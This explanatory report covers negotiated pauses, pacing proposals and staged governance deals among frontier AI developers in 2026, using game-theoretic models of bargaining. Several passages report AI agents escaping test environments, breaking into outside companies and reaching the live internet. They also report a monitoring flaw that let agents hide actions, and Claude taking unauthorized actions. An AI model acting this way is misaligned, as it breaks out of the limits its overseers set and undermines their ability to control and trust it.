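# Negotiated pauses and staged governance deals over AI: when they hold and when they break down

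## What a negotiated pause is and who bargains over it

A negotiated pause on artificial intelligence is an agreement by the companies or governments able to build the most capable AI systems to stop a defined part of that work, for a fixed time or until a stated condition is met. Campaigners have asked for one since 2023. During 2026 the heads of several frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the most capable level of the day) began asking for a milder measure, a slowdown that would bind all of them at once. By early December 2026 they had a voluntary accord with the White House and many proposals, but no agreement to slow or stop any of the work.

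Bargains of this kind are usually between a reformer, who wants to change how an industry works, and an incumbent, an established actor whose consent or compliance the change needs. In AI the same person is often both. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, and has written the best-known plan for restraining it and its rivals. His dual role makes it easier to gather support for the plan but harder to judge his motives. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giants can afford but start-ups cannot.

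### Pause, pacing and staged deal

A pause is an agreed stop to a defined activity, such as training models above a set capability. Pacing means slowing the advance of capabilities without stopping it. Amodei (2026) makes this distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposes that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they have. The term "pacing" is recent, and *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), credits Wang with coining it.

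In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) counts the separation of "pacing" from "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown" among the moves that let so many industry employees sign a common text. But the term is vague, since a trivial delay and a drastic one both count as pacing. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, illustrates the problem by comparing AI development to a car driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He first took Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h, but revised that to 85 after reading the actual numbers. In his view, only stopping the car would be enough. His objection holds only if the precipice is close and nobody can see it coming, which Amodei disputes. Still, it shows why an agreement to pace means almost nothing until somebody specifies how much.

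In a staged deal, obligations and rewards come in steps, and each step depends on the parties completing the one before. Amodei's plan has three steps, but it is not a staged deal because the parties can take them out of order and get no reward for completing one. The proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* comes closer, because a developer could move past each capability threshold only after demonstrating adequate safeguards, which makes permission to continue the reward. Someone has to grant that permission, but OpenAI did not say who would verify compliance or what would happen after a breach, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out.

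Unilateral delays and imposed rules can both look like negotiated pauses. In a unilateral delay, a company stops on its own. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 without knowing whether other laboratories were working to comparable standards, and it says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It received no promise in exchange and could resume whenever it chose. An imposed rule comes from a government. In the early summer of 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models went out of service for several weeks so that the company could comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, as Fortune (2026) reported. Those orders held back finished models, which no agreement among the companies had yet done. But they did not depend on the companies' consent, and a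 government can lift such an order as abruptly as it issued it. Imposed rules and negotiated pauses can still overlap, since fear of a rule can lead companies to negotiate, and a legislature can later write their agreement into law.

### From the 2023 letter to the December 2026 meeting

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all key actors, and a government moratorium if the laboratories would not act. No leading developer stopped. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because nobody could say what the extra months were for. In his view, models of that generation could hardly deceive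 or act on their own, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. His objection to the timing is reasonable, but it leaves open whether starting three years earlier would have helped build the institutions needed for a later pause.

The next large appeal came from inside the companies. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. A week later, the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had more than a thousand signatures. Its signatories warned that automated AI research might outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition deters every company and country from slowing alone. They asked the US government to support an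 international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A count reproduced by thezvi gives 546 signatures from Anthropic (roughly 10 per cent of its staff on LinkedIn's figures), 350 from OpenAI (3 per cent) and 199 from Google and its laboratory DeepMind (2 per cent). Elon Musk's company was missing. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped to shape the wording. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that readers could take the phrase about "emerging risks" to mean either today's security breaches or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate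 but defends it as necessary to get the signatures. The statement is therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but it gives little reason to think they would agree on when to use it.

On 12 September Amodei published his three-step plan. He gave two reasons for writing then: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misdirected agents would try. The steps were these:

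1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, who check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and without conditions.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
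3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, China above all, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

The third step limits the second. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because if they slowed further, Chinese projects that had not slowed down would overtake them.

According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Musk replied "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed at 12:30, and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Late that night, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government. Altman promised to match the pledge on embedded evaluators, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI need not wait for legislation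 or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. The second step, the only one that would slow anything, received general approval, but no one offered terms for it.

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary text on internal controls and outside audits.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) again called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and set out five principles for a law, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Hours later, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published OpenAI's proposal for shared capability thresholds. According to Diario TI, the main difference is that Amodei would leave the decision to law, while OpenAI would leave it to an agreement among laboratories. OpenAI has not been consistent on this. Its policy paper, *a blueprint for a federal framework*, holds that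 democratic processes should set the pace of AI, rather than any single company.

On 3 December, administration officials and the accord's signatories met and set dates for carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). No rewards are tied to meeting these dates, so the timetable does not make the accord a staged deal.

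### Four kinds of bargain

When developers bargain with each other, each offers restraint in return for the same from its rivals. Lawfare cites a market-leading company that expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. So far nobody has taken up that offer. The pledges on embedded evaluators come closest to an exchange, but Anthropic had committed itself whether or not anyone followed, so neither pledge was made in return for the other. Developers want reciprocity because their leads are short. Amodei, quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay can therefore erase a good part of a company's lead.

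Developers who bargain with a government want rules that also bind the least careful competitor and legal cover for talking to rivals about limits, neither of which they can give one another. They may also hope to avoid harsher measures. Berkowitz suggests that the September declarations were perhaps the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others, at a time when Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems. In return, developers can offer access to their models and knowledge of them that officials lack. The government can compel developers, or threaten to, and wants safety without losing ground to China. In the September accord, the leading example, the administration asked for very little. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'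 Safety Accord*.

When states negotiate, each has authority over the developers on its own territory and wants assurance that the other will not use a slowdown to overtake it. The United States and China have got as far as a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced in September 2026, but it sets no limits on AI development. ABC News reports that the agreements Amodei considers possible range from a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, through testing before release, to a speed limit on self-improving systems, which he compares to Cold War caps on missile numbers. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls on advanced chips throughout, which protects the American lead but rules out one of the more valuable concessions it could offer.

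The remaining kind of bargain is between a company that deploys AI and the workforce or industry it enters. Workers can withhold their labour, and rights-holders can refuse permission to use what they own. They want pay, credit and some control over how AI changes their work, while the employer wants production to continue and some freedom to use AI. In September 2023 the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, ended a strike of nearly five months with a contract under which Hollywood studios may not require a writer to use AI. The contract limits how studios use AI but not the training of more capable models, and neither side had to worry about China when negotiating it.

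### Four tests of success

People call such deals successes for different reasons, so it helps to ask separately whether the parties signed, whether they complied, whether the deal changed what would have happened without it, and whether it outlasted a change of circumstances or became a lasting rule.

The White House accord has been signed, but it is too early to judge compliance because the first deadlines fall at the end of December. The pledges on embedded evaluators have a slightly longer, mixed record. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the laboratories have let evaluators in but have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

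Compliance can make a deal look more effective than it is, because parties easily keep promises to do what they already intended. Anthropic had announced its embedded evaluators seventeen days before it signed the accord, so the accord's clause on outside auditors probably changed little at Anthropic. It may have changed more at a signatory with no such plan. The test of effect is the hardest of the four to apply, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the deal. An unsigned understanding can sometimes pass this test. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators came out of a public exchange on social media, and OpenAI might not have made it if Anthropic had not moved first.

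It takes time and some bad luck to show whether a deal will last. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public in a record offering and the Democrats won the midterm elections decisively, in quick succession. Anthropic has hedged its own restraint by presenting its voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The accord's signatories said it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Ya Libnan reported no new laws.

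## When a bargain is possible and why it can unravel

Six companies could sign the September accord because it required little of them. An agreement that slowed them down would have to leave each company better off than if it had carried on, and keep doing so as circumstances changed. Political scientists and economists have worked out when such agreements are possible and what makes them fail, mostly by studying wars and arms races. Their models are simple, but they explain much of what AI companies did and refused to do in 2026.

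### Outside options and the bargaining range

A party's outside option is what it can expect if there is no deal. The bargaining range is the set of terms that every party prefers to its outside option. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) relates the two in disputes between states, and the same reasoning applies to a race between two AI developers. Suppose each has an even chance of winning a prize worth 1, such as dominance of a market. Each also loses 0.1 to spending, accidents and public anger, whether or not it wins. Each then expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from the race. Both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 0.4, so the first developer's share can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The width of this range, 0.2, is the sum of the two developers' losses from racing.

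The same holds for other odds. If the first developer wins with probability p and racing costs the two developers c₁ and c₂, the first will accept any share above p − c₁, and its rival will concede any share below p + c₂. As long as racing costs something, some shares are acceptable to both. Fearon asked why costly fights happen at all and gave three possible reasons: the parties have private information and a motive to misrepresent it, they cannot divide the prize, or they cannot trust each other to keep the terms.

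AI companies guard their results, so each developer may have private information about its chance of winning. If secret results lead two developers each to put their own chance at 0.7, each expects a net 0.6 from racing. No division of a prize worth 1 gives both at least 0.6, so the range of deals both would accept disappears, even though racing is still wasteful.

A decisive lead in AI also looks hard to divide. But Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that indivisibility is not a separate obstacle to a bargain. The parties could draw lots for the prize and avoid the losses of fighting. They don't because the loser would have no reason to respect the result, so the obstacle is again that the parties can't trust each other to keep the terms.

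Anthropic's share prospectus gives some idea of what a developer could lose by pausing. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, more than 80 per cent of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. It has also committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, whatever happens to its business. Such a company would suffer badly if it alone stopped releasing models. It would owe the same amount if every developer stopped, so even a universal pause would need some way to deal with those payments.

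Whether a bargaining range exists also depends on what the parties would give up. Amodei has three reasons for opposing a pause: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Only the worry about authoritarian states would go away if everyone stopped together, so thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and presumes he would not. If that is right, Amodei and the campaigners for a full pause have no bargaining range, and better verification would not create one. They could still have a range for agreeing on a slower pace, which he says he wants.

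### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Two developers may both prefer mutual restraint to a race and still fail to agree, because each would like best of all to race while the other holds back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios uses the same name for the position of the AI laboratories. In a stag hunt, by contrast, each side prefers restraint if the other restrains. The name comes from a story of Rousseau's in which hunters can catch a deer only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can wander off and catch a hare. The same four payoffs can illustrate both games:

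| What the company does | What its rival does | Company's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Company's payoff in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 7 | 10 |
| Races | Restrains | 10 | 7 |
| Races | Races | 3 | 3 |
| Restrains | Races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing beats restraint by 3 whatever the rival does (10 against 7 if the rival restrains, 3 against 0 if it races), so a bare promise to hold back isn't credible. In the stag hunt, the better choice depends on trust. If a company thinks its rival will restrain with probability q, it expects 10q from restraint and 7q + 3(1 − q) from racing, so restraint is better once q exceeds one half. Two companies with identical interests can therefore sensibly both slow down without any penalties, or both race, depending on how much they trust each other.

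Axios sees a prisoner's dilemma because any laboratory or country that slows alone risks commercial, strategic and technological defeat. But that risk exists in both games, as the bottom row of the table shows. Telling the games apart requires knowing what a company would do if it were certain that its rivals had stopped, which nobody has been able to observe.

The limited evidence is mixed on whether AI companies face a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. Somebody who believes this has no temptation to race alone, since the winner would die with everyone else. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement and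 that the company will lose to its rivals without it. An investor who accepts that plan would want rivals to pause, but not Anthropic. People with each of these views may have influence over the same company, so its payoffs could change depending on who is in charge. A prudent negotiator would plan for the prisoner's dilemma, because terms strong enough to hold there will also hold in a stag hunt.

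### What repetition can do, and where it fails

Developers deal with each other repeatedly, so they can punish a broken promise by going back to racing. How well this threat works depends on how much they care about the future. Economists measure this with a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the relationship will end.

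Suppose each company restrains for as long as the other does, and races for ever after a breach. Write T for the payoff from racing against a restrained rival (the temptation), R for mutual restraint and P for mutual racing. A company that keeps its word receives R in every period, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A company that breaks its word receives T once and P ever after, which is worth

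T + δP/(1 − δ).

Keeping the promise is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 10, R = 7 and P = 3, the threshold is 3/7, or about 0.43. Even a company that values next period's payoff half as much as this period's would keep the deal.

Slow detection makes the condition harder to meet. If a cheat can collect the payoff of 10 for k periods before anyone notices, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 3/7. The minimum δ is then about 0.65 for two periods of undetected cheating and about 0.87 for six.

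The calculation also assumes that rivals can retaliate. If a breach instead creates such a large lead that they can no longer respond, the defector keeps earning 10 forever. Breaking the deal is then worth 10/(1 − δ) and keeping it is worth 7/(1 − δ), so breaking it is better at every discount factor below 1. Patience strengthens the incentive to defect here, because a patient company puts more value on a permanent advantage.

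The bargain can fail even when a breach is not certain to bring a permanent lead. If a breach has probability w of bringing one and otherwise ends in an ordinary race, the discount factor needed to sustain the bargain rises to 3/(7(1 − w)). At w = 0.5, it is about 0.86. Once w reaches 4/7, or about 57 per cent, no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

Recursive self-improvement is the main reason to fear a lead of this kind, because a small head start could compound until nobody could catch up. No such lead has appeared in the market so far. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and adds that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed ahead for long. This is fairly good evidence that rivals can respond today, but weaker evidence about 2027 or 2028, because most of it comes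 from years when AI did little of the research on its own successors.

Published models of AI races mostly start from the pessimistic case. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) studied a race in which the first team to finish takes the whole prize. Teams vary in skill, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The less safety the winner has kept, the more likely a disaster that hurts everyone. The danger can grow with the number of teams, with how much each would hate to see another win and, more surprisingly, with how much teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows the race is close has a strong motive to cut corners. Openness among rivals therefore does not always help, though this result concerns knowledge of capabilities rather than of compliance with an agreement. The teams in the model cannot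 make agreements, so it describes their outside option, which is what rivals face if they fail to reach a deal.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked how developers might change the payoffs instead. They listed conditions that favour cooperation, including a small advantage from defecting and little exposure to loss for a company that cooperates while others do not. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if a law or a customer boycott cut the temptation from 10 to 8, the threshold for δ would fall from 0.43 to 0.2. In the stag hunt, compensation that raised a lone restrainer's payoff from 0 to 2 would cut the trust required from one half to one quarter.

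### How a shift in power defeats a deal

A deal can fail even between patient parties who agree about the odds, because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep terms that it will later have the power and the motive to break. This is called a commitment problem. Fearon used it to explain preventive wars, in which a declining state attacks while it still has a good chance of winning. Powell argued that large, rapid shifts in power underlie a range of such failures.

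Suppose a party would win a contest with probability 0.5 now but only 0.2 later, and breakdown lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 whenever it happens. The prize is again worth 1, and the parties will divide it only after the shift. The declining party gets 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 if it breaks off now. If it waits, its rival will have a 0.8 chance of winning after the shift and can get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting, so the rival will accept nothing less than 0.7. That leaves the declining party with at most 0.3, which is less than 0.4, so it breaks the deal now.

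Both sides lose from an immediate breakdown. The rising party also gets only 0.4 from it, and would willingly promise its rival 0.45 to avoid it. But the declining party knows that the rising party could take 0.7 by force once it has grown stronger.

If the declining party's later chance is instead 0.4, the rival can get 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 by fighting, so the declining party can keep up to 0.5. That is more than the 0.4 it would get by breaking off now, so a deal can hold. In general, the declining party breaks off when its chance now minus its own cost exceeds its later chance plus its rival's cost. The deal therefore fails if the shift in power is larger than the joint cost of breakdown. In the example the joint cost is 0.2, so a shift of 0.3 defeats the deal but a shift of 0.1 does not.

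The rule holds only if neither party gives the other anything before the shift. In the failed case, the declining party is short by 0.1, so the deal would survive if its rival gave it slightly more than that in advance and could not take it back. This is one reason to split concessions into steps.

In AI, the party whose power is declining could be a company that gives up its lead by pausing while a rival catches up. It could also be a government that can still shut down a developer this year but may depend on that developer's models for its own defence in three years. Such a government has reason to act early and harshly, even if it would be content with milder terms that it could rely on later.

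A pause can shrink the shift in power, since a freeze that binds everyone equally leaves the leader in the lead. But a pause rarely freezes everything, and a party that keeps buying chips during it will come out stronger. If only one side slows down, it produces the shift that the other side needs. Amodei therefore limits any slowdown by democracies to the size of their lead over China. According to ABC News, he also argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage while making AI much safer. In Fearon's framework, he is claiming that the shift is small and the harm from an unrestrained race is large. Anyone who thinks even a few weeks could decide the contest will reject both the claim and the deal.

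### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Several companies tried restraint in 2026 without a promise from their rivals to do the same. If the reasoning above is right, such restraint should last only where it requires little sacrifice or protects the company itself, and an open-ended promise to stop should be the first to fail.

Anthropic had made a promise of that kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for dangerous capabilities. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap,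 published risk reports and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The fuller argument in the policy, reproduced in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, is that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the bottom row of the table, where a company that restrains itself alone gets 0. The old pledge also had no time limit, so it could have shifted power indefinitely.

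People still argue about how firm the pledge was. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic could have made the commitment conditional from the start, and that the policy clearly read as unconditional. That seems a fair reading of a text that told the public when the company would stop. Still, Anthropic could revise the policy whenever it liked, so the pledge depended on the company's continued willingness to keep it, and Anthropic dropped it before ever having to pause under it.

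By June the company was calling for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing. According to Axios, it was the first frontier developer to do so. It said it could not stop alone because less cautious developers would carry on. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, another post on LessWrong, notes that many readers saw the call as "lip service". The suspicion is hard to dispel because a company that sincerely wants mutual restraint would make the same conditional offer as one that only wants to sound responsible. The offer commits them to nothing until somebody accepts. They would behave differently only when rivals offered verifiable terms, which has not yet happened.

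### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's pause was shorter. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, the company disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI cited its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July and early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical capabilities for cyberattack.

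According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it was important to start building tools for coordinating such pacing across laboratories and countries. Such tools could help turn a unilateral pause into a mutual one.

The second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, some of which let them reach the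 live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before restarting.

The public learned of the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had slowed its own training in response to the pause could have continued to hold back for 22 days with no announcement that OpenAI was training again. Outside checking was also incomplete. A day before the disclosure, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several vulnerabilities they had found during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

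### Anthropic's delay and what it costs

Anthropic, too, had already held back some work. Fortune (2026) reports that starting in April, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security work, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that its product teams paused work on new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. Axios observed that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was actually stopping.

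The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November goes further. Anthropic moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Mynavi News (2026), the delay is meant to improve protection of the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and its alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its makers intend. Smaller-scale research and development continues. Amodei concedes in a footnote, reported by Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, that this work will recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

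The company is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make the next generation of models more capable. Research on safety and security is exempt.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by a software engineer who uses Anthropic's products daily, argues that Anthropic is giving up very little. No outsider saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone will decide when the work is good enough to begin. Meanwhile, its products arrived on time. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. The post also argues that the delay, which the public now took as leadership, was old news that investors had already read as a risk. Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus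 of 26 October that it was putting off pretraining of a new frontier model for more than a month.

Anthropic's reply depends on how close the race is. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American companies have short leads over one another and are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, which also supports his case, since six weeks now would bring roughly as much progress as twelve weeks did then. Anthropic made a similar point in its prospectus, which it had legal reasons to keep accurate. NDTV's *Anthropic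 Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the prospectus warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors.

OpenAI likewise says that its new security standards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It says monitoring requires roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Nobody outside the company can easily check that figure, but the expense of monitoring will continue after both pauses end.

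Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's essay, which is weak evidence that the delay cost the company little, though some critics treat it as proof. The prospectus had disclosed a delay before trading began on 19 November, so the share price could reflect the news from the first day. Index funds also had to buy the stock on the day of the essay, as the Tech Trenches post itself points out. The essay also included the good commercial news that Anthropic was using Claude to replace software it had bought from others, and Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell.

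The critics have a stronger case on verification. Anthropic probably did put off a training run, since a false statement in a prospectus would expose it to lawsuits. But outsiders cannot tell how far the delay set the company back, because they do not know when the run would otherwise have started or how much of the lost progress the smaller-scale work will recover. A rival cannot tell either, so it is unlikely to give up six weeks of its own in return.

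The companies had their own reasons to slow down. Stolen weights would give a competitor Anthropic's product, and agents that break into other firms bring lawsuits and attention from regulators. Amodei adds a hiring motive in his account of what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after hearing about it from a few candidates. thezvi worries that candidates may name a practice only because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, though he expects the effects to be mostly good. A hiring advantage like this gives a company more reason to show restraint alone, and it may well be enough to justify admitting evaluators or delaying a few weeks. It was not enough to sustain an open-ended pledge to stop, which Anthropic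 withdrew while its recruiting was going well.

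## What a deal limits and what sets the limit off

Rivals could not judge Anthropic's six-week delay because they did not know when the training run would otherwise have started. A deal needs a limit that the parties can write down in advance and recognise when they reach it. Some current proposals restrict the computing power spent on research, while others restrict the models that may help with it, what a finished model can do, or the danger it poses. Computing power is the easiest to observe but is only loosely related to danger. A limit on danger itself would address the risk more directly, but it would depend on somebody's judgement.

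AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* has the most detailed set of options. The group, which forecasts AI progress, spent most of a week on it after the employees' statement in July and calls the results tentative. It assumes that the US government would enforce the options, though it thinks an agreement among companies could be enough for some of them.

### A full stop

The simplest option is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally, since these can help build their successors. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. However, a company that pauses releases can still use an unreleased model in its own research.

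To enforce a full stop, the government could require developers to use all their computing power for inference (running finished models) for outside customers. Any capacity that customers didn't use would stand idle. Auditing would be fairly easy, since any frontier training run would be a breach. AI Futures Project believes the government could impose this rule with almost no preparation, but regards it as a stopgap until the government has rules that let training resume.

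A company could still end the pause in a stronger position than it started. It could generate training data and save it for later, and its engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent limit. Their bill would outlaw "superintelligent" AI, which Casar describes as AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Such a ban is harder to apply than a stop on all capability work, because regulators would have to recognise an uncontrollable system before anybody had built it. In practice, they would need to set the limit at a lower level of capability that they could test for.

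### Minimum shares of computing power

A deal could let a developer continue some capabilities research but reserve most of its computing power for other uses. In AI Futures Project's example, at least 70 per cent goes to outside customers and at least 25 per cent to safety research, which leaves at most 5 per cent for improving capabilities. The developer would still earn money from customers, which matters to a company with fixed payments for chips and servers, such as Anthropic.

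Safety research is hard to police because much of it also makes models more capable, and a company knows far better than a regulator what each project does. The group proposes making companies publish the code and results of everything they run on the safety share. A company that used that share for capability research would pay for all of it and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the work and wouldn't need to judge its purpose.

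A company that must publish everything may keep its best code out of its safety experiments, and so learn less from them about the models it actually uses. The group therefore suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 per cent, so that little harm would follow even if all of it went to capabilities. Companies could withhold code that reveals a model's architecture, and researchers could ask auditors for further exceptions. The share would rise to 25 per cent once the arrangement was producing more safety than capability.

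A developer could get around the customer share by selling access to a friendly outside firm, having that firm use the model to generate training data, and buying the data back. It could also train on records of its customers' conversations. The group would forbid both. It thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to catch violations if the penalties were harsh, but it prefers auditors with extensive access inside the company.

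How much would such a rule slow progress? Suppose that the rate of progress rises with the square root of the computing power spent on research, and that a company cuts research from 50 per cent of its computing power to 5 per cent. Research then has a tenth of the computing power it had before, but progress slows only by a factor of

√(50/5) = √10 ≈ 3.2.

What used to take a year would take a little over three years, not ten. The slowdown is smaller if safety research also advances capabilities. AI Futures Project assumes that this help is equivalent to another 5 per cent of computing power, which raises the effective research share to 10 per cent and reduces the slowdown to a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

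The square root is only an illustration, and the group's own projections use a fuller model. But under any relation with diminishing returns, a drastic cut in computing power produces a much milder cut in speed. The slowdown also fades as companies build data centres. Once a company's total computing power has grown tenfold, 5 per cent of it is as much as 50 per cent was at the start, so the shares would have to shrink over time to hold the pace steady.

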